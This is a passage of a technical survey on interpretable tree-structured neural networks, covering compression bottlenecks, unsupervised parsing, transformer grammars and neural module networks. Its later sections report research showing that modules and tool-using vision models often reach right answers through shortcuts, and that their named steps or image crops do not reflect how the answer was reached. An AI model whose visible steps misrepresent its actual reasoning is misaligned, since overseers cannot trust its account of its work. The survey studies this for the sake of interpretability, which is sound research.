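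A new network then trains on the combined trees. It no longer has to search for structure, and it gets larger states, a much weaker penalty and nearly five times as many training steps. Over seven pools, these final networks averaged 93% valid trees (ranging from 84% to 99%) and rebuilt 93% of sentences exactly. Most errors occurred in sentences of seven or eight words.

The final networks' trees matched the reference tree 49% of the time. Their F1 was 78 against the reference and 98 against the closest valid tree, so most of the mismatches were other valid trees.

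The test slightly favors the 93% reconstruction figure. To test a final network, Kemal and Lieck try every possible tree and use the one with the lowest total loss, which includes the errors in the rebuilt words. The figure therefore measures how much the vector and a well-chosen tree can preserve together.

The method trains without reference trees, but the researchers knew the test results when they decided to keep eight networks. A rule they had set on a different grammar gave combined trees that were about five points less accurate. Combining trees removes the need to know which network in a pool is best, but the combined trees never beat that network, which in two pools was already perfect on the training sentences.

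### Was tight compression the reason?

The first-round networks were much better at finding trees than at rebuilding sentences. Their median rate of exact reconstruction was 15% to 20%. Kemal and Lieck initially attribute this to the tight bottleneck, which is meant to force the network to find structure at the expense of detail.

Their later tests point to a different explanation. They took four networks that had found the grammar and trained them for another 12,500 steps with the same penalty, after resetting the learning rate:

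| Seed | Valid trees, before | Valid trees, after | Rebuilt exactly, before | Rebuilt exactly, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 90% | 86% | 9% | 65% |
| 74 | 99% | 97% | 17% | 64% |
| 93 | 100% | 33% | 6% | 85% |
| 134 | 100% | 100% | 17% | 71% |

Stopping training early had evidently caused much of the poor reconstruction. Loosening the penalty during the extra training didn't improve reconstruction further. In another test, a final network with a stronger penalty than in the first round still rebuilt 86% of sentences. Kemal and Lieck conclude that a single network falls short because it has to search for trees and rebuild words at the same time, and that fixed trees remove this conflict.

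The network with seed 93 found grammatical trees, then lost most of them and became the best of the four at reconstructing sentences. This fits poorly with the original hypothesis, because the network should have kept the trees if they were always the most efficient way to compress. With a smoothly falling learning rate it kept more of them, ending at 80% valid trees and 72% exact reconstruction. Further training also often worsened the trees of first-round networks, which is why Kemal and Lieck stop after 2,500 steps.

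Three of the four networks kept nearly all of their valid trees, so the hypothesis may be roughly right. Comparing first-round networks trained with and without the penalty would show more directly how much compression contributes.

### Soft merging worked nearly as well

Kemal and Lieck also compared three ways for a first-round network to pass a vector up from a stretch of words. They used the same 24 seeds and data each time:

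| Method | First round: valid trees (median) | Final network: valid trees | Final network: rebuilt exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard choice with noise, straight-through | 55.2% | 98.9% | 94.3% |
| Hard choice of the highest score | 32.8% | 99.4% | 92.5% |
| Soft blend of all splits | 44.3% | 94.8% | 92.0% |

With the final network's trees, one hard method gets one more test example wrong than the other. Soft blending gets seven or eight more wrong than they do, which is a small loss for a method whose states mix several trees.

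But this doesn't make blended states readable, because the final network trains on fixed trees whichever method the first round used, so its states are not blended. Soft merging only had to produce trees good enough for the vote.

*Unsupervised Parsing with S-DIORA* (Drozdov, Rongali and colleagues, 2020) replaced DIORA's blending with hard choices, added beam search, and got better trees on newspaper text. Because it made both changes, the improvement can't be credited to the hard choices alone.

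### Word categories came and went

The best first-round network learned to group words by category without any category labels. For 16 of the 19 words, the most similar word vector belonged to a word of the same category. In a final network that parsed almost equally well, this was true of only seven words, and most word vectors were nearly at right angles to each other.

Stronger compression alone doesn't seem to explain the grouping. The first-round penalty was 20 times stronger than the final network's, but when Kemal and Lieck raised the final network's penalty above the first-round level, the words didn't regroup. They suspect that the grouping comes from having to find the trees, but they haven't isolated the cause.

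Li and Eisner got a different result when they compressed ELMo's word vectors for a parser that learned from reference trees. Moderate compression grouped words clearly by part of speech, although training never included those labels. Too much compression destroyed the grouping. Moderate compression also removed much of the information about each word's identity. A classifier failed to recover the word's stem in 66% to 89% of cases, depending on the ELMo layer.

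The two results are consistent if they depend on what information each network has to keep. A parser often needs a word's category, such as verb, but seldom the specific word. The final merging network has to restore the exact word, so keeping all 19 vectors far apart is useful. The first-round network restored few sentences exactly and may have kept each word's category but lost the word itself. Checking whether its wrong words usually come from the right category would test this.

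Although 99% of the final network's trees were valid, someone who found no categories in its word vectors might wrongly conclude that it hadn't learned the grammar. The comparison covers only single words. To test a phrase, researchers could replace its state with that of another phrase of the same shape and see whether the rebuilt sentence changes only in that phrase.

### Obstacles to using natural text

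Kemal and Lieck make no claims about real language. Scoring all trees takes computation that grows with the cube of the sentence length, so they expect to need an approximation. Testing the final network is even harder because it involves trying every tree, and the number of trees rises from 429 for an eight-word sentence to almost 1.8 billion for a 20-word sentence.

Natural text also has no complete list of valid trees, so researchers would have to go back to comparing trees with a single reference and couldn't tell a different valid analysis from a mistake. The final network inherits any error that most of the voting networks share. Researchers would need a rule for choosing how many networks to keep that doesn't depend on the test results, and the one attempt to carry such a rule over from another grammar failed.

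In *StrAE*, Opper, Prokhorov and Siddharth (2023) trained a network with a similar bottleneck on real sentences from Wikipedia, where it must rebuild each sentence from its root vector. One version chooses its own tree by always merging the two most similar neighbours. It averaged 45.1 over nine tests of word and sentence meaning, close to the 46.2 of the version given a parser's trees, but Opper and colleagues say its trees don't resemble syntax. *Banyan* (2024), a later network of this kind, also merges greedily. Neither shows which trees a network would find in natural text if it compared all possible trees.

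Kemal and Lieck think making a single network reliable would be more useful than improving the vote. They suggest also training it to predict words from their context, as DIORA does. This might help, since DIORA's results vary little between seeds. But any grammar the network then found would be weaker evidence that compression alone leads to structure.

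## Tree-structured models of natural text

Most models that learn trees from real sentences do so by predicting words, which Kemal and Lieck suggest adding to their compression model. The best models that receive no trees in training now reach a parse F1 of 65 to 68 on English newspaper text, where right-branching trees score about 40. Other models learn from sentences that already have trees and build a separate state for every phrase. Researchers have examined some of these states and found that they show a phrase's grammatical type quite well but keep less of its wording than an ordinary network's states do.

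### A memory that forgets in order

An LSTM's forget gates set how much of each entry in its memory vector to keep when a new word arrives. *Ordered Neurons* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2018) ranks the entries and ties the gates together, so that erasing one entry also erases all the entries below it. The low entries should then hold information about short phrases, and the high ones information about clauses or the whole sentence.

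The network computes such gates by adding up softmax weights from the lowest entry to the highest. With four entries, weights of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 give gates of 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The network then keeps a tenth of the lowest entry and all of the highest. The gates sum to 2.7, so it erases the equivalent of 4 − 2.7 = 1.3 entries. A second set of gates, which falls from 1 to 0, controls how far up the ranking the network writes the new word.

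The network should erase a lot of its stored information when a long phrase ends, so Shen and colleagues use the amount erased at each word to draw a tree. They split the sentence just before the word where the most is erased, then split each part the same way.

The network was trained only to predict the next word, on about a million words of newspaper text. Over five runs, the trees from its second layer had an average F1 of 47.7 against reference trees, compared with 39.8 for right-branching trees and 19 for the Gumbel Tree-LSTM. But the first and third layers scored only 20.0 and 36.6, and without reference trees nobody would know which layer to use.

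Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, applied the same procedure to an ordinary LSTM and got 47.0. The ordered gates therefore added less than a point, though they added five on sentences of up to ten words.

The procedure also can't produce every tree. Suppose the correct tree for "some trees grow branches leftwards" is ((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards)). To separate "some trees" from the rest, "grow" must have the largest amount in the sentence. The next step then splits off "grow" by itself, because it also has the largest amount within "grow branches leftwards", and the phrase "grow branches" never forms. The procedure can produce 13 of the 14 binary trees for five words, but fewer than half of those for ten words.

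The procedure tends to produce trees that branch to the right, as English does. If the amounts of forgetting are random, a group at the end of the sentence is twice as likely to appear as an equally long group at the start. When Dyer and colleagues reversed the procedure, the LSTM's score fell from 47.0 to 33.8. Some of that drop may have another cause, because the reversed version also moves each split from before the word to after it, where forgetting is less likely to mark the end of a phrase. With random amounts, this bias adds less than two points of F1. The gates evidently carry some information about phrases, but probably less than a score of 47.7 suggests.

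Even if this network produced a perfect tree, the nodes would have no states of their own, because all the words share one vector and no part of it is specific to the phrase "some trees".

### Grammars with a list of symbols

DIORA, the word-predicting network from 2019, computes a vector for every stretch of a sentence. One pass blends all the ways of splitting the stretch, and a second pass computes another vector for the words outside it. Only the tree people extract afterwards is discrete. In S-DIORA, the merges are discrete too, but the node states are still vectors.

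A neural probabilistic grammar has discrete node states, each chosen from a fixed list of symbols with no preset meaning. Its rules replace a symbol with two symbols or with a word, and a network computes the probability of each rule. Training raises each sentence's total probability over all its possible trees, so it needs no reference trees.

In such a grammar, the words inside a phrase depend on the rest of the sentence only through the phrase's symbol, which is a very strict bottleneck. The largest grammar in *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) has 4,096 symbols for phrases, so each phrase can pass on at most 12 bits. Some related grammars loosen the bottleneck by giving each sentence an extra vector that influences all of its rules. This allows leakage, in the sense used earlier, because the vector can carry information from one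 phrase to another.

Most neural grammars use large networks to compute the rule probabilities. Yamaki and colleagues instead give each symbol a vector of 512 numbers and use one formula to score how well a child b suits a parent a:

score = Σₖ rₖ · (Σᵢ aᵢ · bᵢ₊ₖ)

Positions that run past the end of the vector wrap around to the start. The whole grammar shares one vector r for left children, one for right children and one for words. Exchanging a and b generally changes the score, so the formula distinguishes a parent from its child. When Yamaki and colleagues tried similar formulas that ignore this order, F1 fell by 12 to 14 points.

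They also constrain the symbols' vectors so that the distance between two vectors reflects how much the symbols' preferred children differ. This makes the grammar easier to read, because people can find symbols with similar roles by looking for vectors that are close together.

The table shows F1 on the standard set of newspaper test sentences, as Yamaki and colleagues list it:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
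| Left-branching trees | 8.7 |
| Right-branching trees | 39.5 |
| Ordered Neurons | 47.7 |
| S-DIORA | 57.6 |
| Simple Neural PCFG, retrained | 59.7 |
| Holographic Neural PCFG | 64.6 |
| Holographic Neural PCFG, trained with paraphrases | 68.1 |
| Best possible binary trees | 84.3 |

The Simple Neural PCFG scored 65.1 in its original paper, slightly more than the new grammar. The new grammar's clearer advantage is that its scores vary less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.4 over five runs, compared with 4.3 for the retrained Simple Neural PCFG. To reach the score of 68.1, a large language model first paraphrased the training sentences, and training then rewarded trees whose phrases recur in the paraphrases. Without paraphrases, the grammar scored between 33.7 (Basque) and 59.5 (Japanese) on ten other languages.

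The groupings depend partly on the model's design. Park and Kim found that two different kinds of unsupervised parser agree less with each other than two runs of the same kind do. They attribute this to different biases towards left- or right-branching trees.

F1 is also computed without the symbols. As with other discrete codes, people would have to work out what each symbol means from the phrases it covers. The list of symbols may also be less informative than it looks, because different symbols in neural grammars can end up with nearly the same rules.

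### Phrases as vectors on a stack

Recurrent neural network grammars learn from sentences with hand-annotated trees, and generate a sentence together with its tree. At each step, the model opens a phrase of a certain type, adds a word, or closes the current phrase. When it closes a phrase, a small recurrent network combines the phrase's parts on the stack into a single vector, which replaces them.

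The original model chose each step using the stack, a list of all the words so far and a list of all its past steps. The list of words lets information about a closed phrase bypass the phrase's vector. In *What Do Recurrent Neural Network Grammars Learn About Syntax?*, Kuncoro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016) removed these components to see which ones mattered. Perplexity in the table is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between, so lower is better. The F1 scores are far higher than those above because these models were trained on reference trees.

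| Version | Parse F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 93.3 | 105.2 |
| Without the list of steps | 93.2 | 105.7 |
| Without the list of words | 93.3 | 106.1 |
| Without the stack | 92.5 | 113.1 |
| Stack only | 93.6 | 101.2 |

The model did best when all information about a closed phrase had to pass through that phrase's vector. Without the stack, it predicted words hardly better than an ordinary LSTM, which had a perplexity of 113.4. These results are some of the best evidence that a bottleneck can help with real sentences. Kuncoro and colleagues suspect that the full model picked up accidental patterns in the two lists. But removing either list alone made perplexity slightly worse, which their explanation doesn't account for. The training set was also small, about a million words.

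To see what the vectors hold, they changed the composition function so that a phrase's vector is mainly a weighted average of its parts, mixed with a vector for the phrase's type. In "the final hour", "hour" gets a weight of 0.81, "final" 0.18 and "the" almost none, which matches the usual view that a noun phrase centres on its noun. But when "handle" combines with its object, the object gets 0.91, although linguists treat the verb as the main word.

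When "to" combines with a verb phrase, "to" gets a weight of 0.99. The resulting vector contains only a faint trace of the verb phrase's meaning, though later steps could amplify it. The weights also depend on what is on the stack outside the phrase, so the same phrase can get different vectors in different sentences.

Kuncoro and colleagues also trained a version on trees without phrase types. In a plot of its phrase vectors, noun phrases, verb phrases and other types still formed largely separate clusters. The model grouped some phrases by their first word instead, such as those starting with "for" or "at", even where linguists label them differently. So a person can read something like a grammatical category from these vectors, although the plot doesn't show whether the model uses it.

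### Ordered Memory with supplied trees

*Explicitly Modeling Syntax in Language Models* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2020) turns Ordered Memory into a language model called Syntactic Ordered Memory. Ordered Memory finds its own trees, but Syntactic Ordered Memory needs parsed sentences for training. It first predicts where the next word will attach to the tree. A recurrent network then reads the finished phrases on the stack, from oldest to newest, and predicts the word.

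The model initially trained badly because it was given only correct partial trees and never learned to continue after its own parsing mistakes. Its perplexity on newspaper text was 129.3. Shen and colleagues then let it make mistakes during training and trained it toward the best tree it could still reach, which lowered perplexity to 77.7.

Replacing the reference trees with left-branching ones gave a perplexity of 82.0, so correct grammar contributed only a modest part of the improvement. Supplying the correct trees during testing lowered perplexity to 60.9. That figure overstates the model's performance, because whoever drew the trees had already seen the words the model had to predict.

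One version of the model splits each state into 300 numbers for meaning and 100 for grammar. Parsing errors adjust only the grammar part, which never receives information from the meaning part. This tells people where to look for a phrase's type. But the researchers tested the split only by how well the model predicted words and trees, so we don't know how well it separates meaning from grammar.

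### A bottleneck made of attention

In each of its many layers, a transformer computes the state of each token by attending to earlier tokens, which means averaging their states with learned weights. *Transformer Grammars* (Sartran, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added a bottleneck by restricting which tokens each token can attend to.

The model reads and writes sentences with their brackets, for example:

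(S (NP the blue bird NP) (VP sings VP) S)

NP stands for noun phrase and VP for verb phrase. The closing bracket "NP)" attends to the parts of its phrase and forms a state for "the blue bird". Later tokens can attend to that state but not to the three words, so when the model reaches "sings", all its information about the bird comes from the phrase's state.

Sartran and colleagues compared this model with two ordinary transformers of the same size, one trained on the same bracketed text and one on words alone. Each figure averages 100 training runs on about 40 million words. The grammar tests check whether a model assigns words higher or lower probability where the rules of English grammar imply it should.

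| Model | Perplexity, single sentences | Perplexity, whole documents | Grammar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 31.2 | 23.1 | 69.5% |
| Brackets, free attention | 29.8 | 22.1 | 80.2% |
| Transformer Grammar | 30.3 | 26.3 | 82.5% |

Most of the improvement on the grammar tests came from the brackets, and the bottleneck added a little more. The Transformer Grammar, with 252 million parameters, did better on these tests than Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that scored 79.7%. The bottleneck made predictions much worse on whole documents, where the model has to represent each earlier sentence with a single state.

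Sartran and colleagues examined which words the Transformer Grammar predicted worse than the free transformer. It typically gave a correct common word about 5% less probability, but a correct rare word about 42% less. It also did badly on words that had appeared in an earlier sentence but not yet in the current one, perhaps because it could not look back and copy them.

Their probes of the states agree with this. A simple probe could easily identify a phrase's immediate parts, such as a determiner, an adjective and a noun, from its closing bracket's state. But detecting whether the phrase contained a particular word was much harder than with either of the ordinary transformers.

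The bottleneck is looser than a recursive network's. A phrase has a state in each of the 16 layers, and later tokens draw on all of them, so a swap test would have to replace all 16. In the upper layers, the state for "sings" already contains information about the bird, which the verb phrase's state can pick up. Sartran and colleagues argue that training discourages this, because later tokens can get the same information more directly from the noun phrase. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much outside information the phrase states contain.

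### Larger models without the bottleneck

Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, tested more than ten new designs that build phrase states. Overall, such models did better than an ordinary transformer on grammar tests and at writing summaries. But their irregular attention patterns prevent most of them from easily using the fast attention software that large models rely on.

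The designs also did consistently better when later tokens still had access to the words inside finished phrases. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice on larger models. The table shows four of its models with 500 million parameters, trained on BBC news. The summary score measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. Each sentence pair contains a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, and the model should assign the grammatical one a higher probability.

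| Model | Summaries | Grammar tests | Sentence pairs | Perplexity, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 23.1 | 80.9% | 72.3% | 14.0 |
| Brackets, free attention | 23.6 | 80.7% | 83.7% | 13.9 |
| Phrase states, words still visible | 22.1 | 81.6% | 83.2% | 14.0 |
| Transformer Grammar | 20.7 | 79.6% | 83.3% | 15.5 |

Here the full bottleneck did not improve grammar results and made the model worse at summaries and at predicting documents. Writing out the brackets was enough to produce the large improvement on sentence pairs. Wang and colleagues also tried restricting only half of the attention heads, which operate in parallel within each layer. This gave the lowest perplexity, 13.8, but the unrestricted heads let information bypass the phrase states.

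Brackets make a text 2.4 to 3.2 times as long, so a model does more computation per word. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained models on text with meaningless pause tokens between the words, which add computation but no grammar. With a billion parameters and about 100 billion words and word pieces of training text, the better bracket model averaged 55.9% over 11 tasks, such as answering science questions, compared with 55.8% for the model with two pauses after each word and 53.2% for the model trained on words alone. So on these tasks, extra computation may account for most of the brackets' benefit. The bracket model kept a small lead on grammar tests, with 89.0% compared with 86.6% for the pause model and 88.0% for words alone.

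Training the billion-parameter models took 385 hours on 64 graphics processors. Before the bracket models could be trained, a parser had to process all their text. Wang and colleagues didn't train a model with the full bottleneck at this size. In an earlier version of their software, restricted attention made training more than a third slower.

### Why sentences resist the approach

Work on natural text mixes two aims, recovering the tree that a linguist would draw and finding out what the state for a phrase contains. Success at one is little evidence of success at the other. The Holographic Neural PCFG finds many of the linguists' groupings, but researchers still have to work out what its symbols mean. Transformer Grammars are trained on a parser's trees, so the only open question for them is what the states contain.

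Ambiguity, as in the earlier sentence about the elephant and the pajamas, mainly hinders the first aim. Language models that use trees can handle it by summing a sentence's probability over many trees. Sartran and colleagues use up to 300 per sentence, though for documents they keep only the most probable tree of each earlier sentence. People could also read several trees and report how probable each one is, so ambiguity adds work but is not a fundamental obstacle.

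*Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods* argues that a collection of reference trees always follows one fixed linguistic convention, while the most useful structure seems to depend on the task. A model's tree can therefore differ from the reference without being wrong. Testing whether the tree helps to predict the network's behaviour would avoid this problem, but it requires interventions.

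The second aim is harder to meet when a phrase's meaning depends on context. A strictly recursive network gives "the bank" the same state in a sentence about money as in one about a river. One option is to let the state include information from outside the phrase, as SPINN's running summary does and the upper layers of a Transformer Grammar can, but then the state no longer represents the phrase alone. The other is to keep both meanings in the state until the context makes clear which is meant, which needs more capacity and so leaves more room for leakage. Comparing a phrase's states across many sentences would at least show how much a network relies on context.

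Phrases in natural text also have no agreed value for a state to hold. The state for [MIN 4 7] should hold a 4, but "the blue bird" has no such answer, and a sentiment rating captures only one aspect of its meaning. Kuncoro and colleagues' clusters suggest a partial solution, which is to read only the phrase's grammatical category. People could also define the value by its effect on the model's later predictions. Two phrases would have the same value for a model if replacing one's state with the other's left those predictions unchanged, just as two lists that evaluate to 4 should have the same value. Zhao and colleagues point out that their models are trained only to predict words, with no specific target for combining phrases. Adding such a target would specify part of the meaning in advance, as the sentiment labels did.

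The last difficulty is that models do well without tree structure. Wang and colleagues found that brackets raised grammar scores by about 12 points in models with 100 million parameters, but by at most 2 points in models with a billion. The two sizes were trained on different text, so scale may not be the only reason for the difference. Trees could still be worth having for readability, even if they don't improve accuracy, but readability depends on the bottleneck. The models that scaled best used brackets with free attention, which lets later tokens ignore the phrase states entirely.

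Wang and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a closing bracket could summarize its phrase even when nothing forces the model to use it that way. Replacing the model's states at one closing bracket with those from another, while keeping the words the same, would show how much the model relies on those states.

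## Module networks: do named steps do what their names say?

Every node in a neural module network has a named job, such as "find" or "count", so people know what it should output and can check it, even though there is no agreed value for each phrase. Researchers who checked found networks with the correct tree and good accuracy whose modules often didn't do the jobs they were named for.

### From a question to a tree of modules

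*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced module networks to answer questions about images. A parser turns the question into a tree, and a program then assembles a network of the same shape. Unlike a recursive network, a module network fills each node with a function from a small set.

The question "Is there a red shape above a circle?" needs five modules. One marks the red shapes and another marks the circles, each by producing a heatmap with a number for every position in the image. A third shifts the circle heatmap upwards, and a fourth keeps the positions active in both the red heatmap and the shifted one. The last checks whether anything is left and answers yes or no. A person can view each heatmap as a picture.

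The training data contain only images, questions and answers, with no correct heatmaps to compare the modules' outputs against. Andreas and colleagues expected the modules to specialise simply because training uses them in many different trees.

Their full model also combined the modules' prediction with that of a recurrent network outside the tree. This network read only the question, so it could predict that a bear is brown without any image. In a later version, *Learning to Reason* (2017), modules can use features of the whole image and of the question as well as their children's outputs. A module near the root could therefore redo the work of the modules below it.

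### One question, step by step

Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*, built modules for questions about a written passage. Their example is "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?" (A field goal is a scoring kick in American football.) Suppose the passage reads: "Smith kicked a 48-yard field goal in the first quarter. In the second, Jones kicked one from 31 yards and Brown one from 40."

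Each module passes on weights over the words of the passage, which add up to 1. If every module did its job, the weights would be:

| Module | Job | Smith, 48 yards | Jones, 31 yards | Brown, 40 yards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| find | Mark every field goal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| filter | Keep those in the second quarter | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| find-max-num | Pick the longest | 0 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| relocate | Move from the kick to the kicker | 0 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

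The third module is soft so that gradients can pass through it. It computes how likely each number is to be the largest of three random draws from the weights. The probability that all three draws are 31 is 0.5³, or 0.125. Otherwise, the largest is 40.

Suppose "find" puts all its weight on Brown's kick straight away. The next two modules leave that weight unchanged, and "relocate" gives Brown a weight of 1. The answer is still correct, and its probability rises from 0.875 to 1, so in this example training rewards the shortcut more than the intended steps.

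"Find" can take the shortcut because its word vectors come from BERT, a language model that processes the question and the passage together. The vector for "field goal" can already encode "longest" and "second quarter". Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) found in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* that, on questions about the longest or shortest field goal, "find" selected that one directly. This hurt the network on counting questions, which require finding all the field goals.

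### Measuring faithfulness

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) made the first systematic check of such outputs in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. They call a network faithful if each module's output is what a person would expect from the module's name. They supplied the correct programs for this test, so parsing mistakes couldn't affect the result.

In their image task, the network reads a sentence about two photographs and decides whether it is true. "All the dogs are black" becomes:

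equal(count(find(dogs)), count(filter(find(dogs), black)))

One image showed two dogs, only one of them black. The network correctly answered "false", but "find" missed one of the dogs. Subramanian and colleagues attribute this to "find" also doing the work of "filter". If "find" marked only the black dog, the counts of dogs and black dogs should both have been 1 and the answer "true", so a later module must have compensated for the mistake.

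Experts drew the correct boxes for 536 examples to score the modules. An object detector proposes 36 boxes per image, and each module gives every box a probability. A box counts as selected if its probability is above 0.5, and as correct if it overlaps enough with a drawn box. The score is the F1 of each example, averaged over examples, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector misses some objects, so even perfect modules could reach only 0.89.

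The first module network answered 71.2% of examples correctly, and LXMERT, the model it was built on, answered 71.7% without modules. The module network's faithfulness score was 0.11.

That number depends on how strict the scoring is. It rises to 0.25 if there is no penalty for selecting a box that only partly covers the right object, and to 0.39 if each use of a module counts separately. Some low scores also reflect poor recognition. In the error analysis, "find" averaged 0.71 on dogs but 0.05 on safety pins, which are rare in the data.

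For text, the researchers marked the correct spans for 215 questions from DROP, a collection of questions about football games and historical events. A module's score is the sum of −ln(weight) over the marked spans, so lower is better. In the example above, the intended output of "find" scores 3 × ln 3, or 3.3. If "find" instead put 98% of its weight on Brown's kick and 1% on each of the others, it would score 9.2.

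One text network was trained on correct programs for 4,000 questions, but without any supervision of the modules' outputs. Its average score was 11.2, the worst of the five versions tested, although its answers were among the best. Training on the correct tree evidently didn't make the modules do what their names say.

Both tests compare the modules' outputs with people's expectations, but neither changes an output to see whether the final answer changes. A module could therefore score well even if later modules didn't use its output.

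### Remedies and what they cost

The remedies for images were making the "count" module less flexible, hiding the rest of the sentence from each module, and pretraining "find" and "filter" on labelled bounding boxes from another dataset.

| Version | Accuracy | Faithfulness, all modules | Faithfulness, "find" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Count that adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
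| Count that also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| The same, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| The same, labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| The same, both | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The flexible "count" module had access to the image features, so it could find the objects itself. The simplest replacement has no learned weights and only adds up the probabilities of the boxes. This creates a strict bottleneck, because the count has to come from the modules below, yet faithfulness rose only to 0.28. Any three boxes with a probability of 1 give a count of three, whatever they show, so a tree of named modules determines where a result appears but not what it means.

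Hiding the other words can provide part of that. In one image, "find" failed to mark any llamas, presumably because it also received the word "eating" and these llamas weren't eating. With the other words hidden, it marked them correctly. Using both remedies gave the best faithfulness, about half of what was attainable, but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

Direct supervision worked better on text. It improved the average score from 11.2 to 6.5, and answer F1 rose from 65.3 to 65.7. The labels came from simple rules, such as taking the number nearest to each mention of "touchdown" as its length, so nobody had to mark outputs by hand.

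Removing a module that could answer any question directly also improved faithfulness, from 9.5 to 6.9, but lowered the answers' F1 from 63.5 to 60.8. Subramanian and colleagues also write that faithfulness got significantly worse, at 8.4, without the modules for sorting and comparing. That score is worse than 6.5 but better than 11.2, so it doesn't clearly support their claim.

Designers may be tempted to add a catch-all module because many questions don't fit the available steps. On a chosen quarter of DROP, the module network built by Gupta, Lin and colleagues had an F1 of 77.4, compared with 76.5 for the best ordinary network. On the whole collection, it scored 65.4, compared with 72.8 for the ordinary network. Training on questions that the modules couldn't express also made them worse at their named steps, because training adjusted them to produce the right answer anyway.

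Gupta, Singh and colleagues found a remedy that needs no labels for the modules' outputs. Answering either "What was the shortest field goal?" or "How many field goals were scored?" starts with finding the field goals, so training can penalise any difference between what "find" outputs for the two questions. If "find" picked out only the shortest field goal for both, the count would be wrong. This training improved both the answers and the modules' outputs, though the two outputs can match and still be wrong.

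It is less clear whether faithful modules help with new kinds of question. When Subramanian and colleagues trained text networks on questions about maximums and tested them on minimums, supervising the modules' outputs raised the F1 from 32.3 to 78.3. But in three similar tests on images, the least faithful network tended to do best.

The underlying problem also occurs outside these modules. Training a network through a fixed program can teach it to produce false symbols that lead to the right answer, which *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) calls the "program pitfall". In one case, a network confused small and large objects but answered correctly because the program happened not to use the object in question.

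### Language models that write the program

Newer systems avoid this kind of training. In VisProg and ViperGPT, both from 2023, a language model writes a short program that calls separate, already trained tools. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) describes them as recent module networks. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun, 2023) shows what ViperGPT might write for "How many black cats are in the image?" The program calls an object detector to find the cats, checks each one for the property "black", and returns the number that have it.

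The "count" step here can only count, because it is an ordinary line of Python. Nothing leads the detector to return only black cats either, since it receives only the word "cat" and is not trained on the final answers. The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes written code as giving a "glass-box" view in which each line is a verifiable step.

That is true of the steps themselves, but most of the reasoning can happen inside a single step, where it can't be read. One of ViperGPT's tools is BLIP-2, a network that can answer whole questions about images, and a program that passes a question on to it is readable but explains very little about how the answer was reached. When Khandelwal and colleagues removed all the other tools, ViperGPT kept 95% of its average performance on questions with free-form answers. It kept 84% when they removed only BLIP-2, so the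 other tools could partly replace BLIP-2. ViperGPT's advantage over BLIP-2 alone disappeared when the researchers stopped choosing the tools separately for each task.

The programs seem to cause fewer errors than the vision tools they call. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) inspected 100 VisProg examples from each of three collections and traced most errors to the vision tools and very few to the programs. *VIRO* (2026) reduces failures further by allowing only a small set of operations and checking each program before running it. But this check covers only the program's form, so a program can pass without fitting the question.

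*GeoScope* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a visible number can be far from the truth. Its system answers questions about very large aerial images. The language model that writes the program is given neither the image nor the answer options, so it cannot encode the answer in the program, a risk described earlier for trees. A vision model then locates and counts objects, and ordinary geometry gives the directions.

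In a test of the counting step alone, the vision model reported 10 vehicles in a view that contained 33. Most of the eight models tested began to undercount at about five objects. The system therefore splits any view with a higher count into smaller views and adds up their counts, which gave 30 in this case. The vision model also got only about two thirds of directions right, even when both objects were marked. Computing directions from the boxes instead made that step readable and more accurate.

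So people can read the program, the boxes and the numbers that pass between steps, and they can rerun the ordinary code. But they can't see why the language model chose that program or how each vision tool reached its result.

### When one model makes the calls and reads the results

Other recent systems train a single model to request operations on an image, usually cropping and enlarging part of it, and then to continue from the result. These models are again trained on final answers, so their steps may not do what their names say. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, found that only 57% of correct answers from one such model, DeepEyes, and 43% from another, Pixel-Reasoner, came with a crop that contained the object in question. *FaithEyes* (2026) points out that many training methods give a bonus whenever a correct answer comes with a crop, whether or not the crop helped.

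Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, ran the intervention that the earlier module tests lacked by replacing every crop with one from a random part of the same image. They also measured how much each crop changed the model's preference between answers. The last column shows runs in which the model was almost certain of the answer before its first crop or no crop made a real difference.

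| Model | Accuracy, real crops | Accuracy, random crops | Runs where crops didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% | 72.8% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% | 70.7% |

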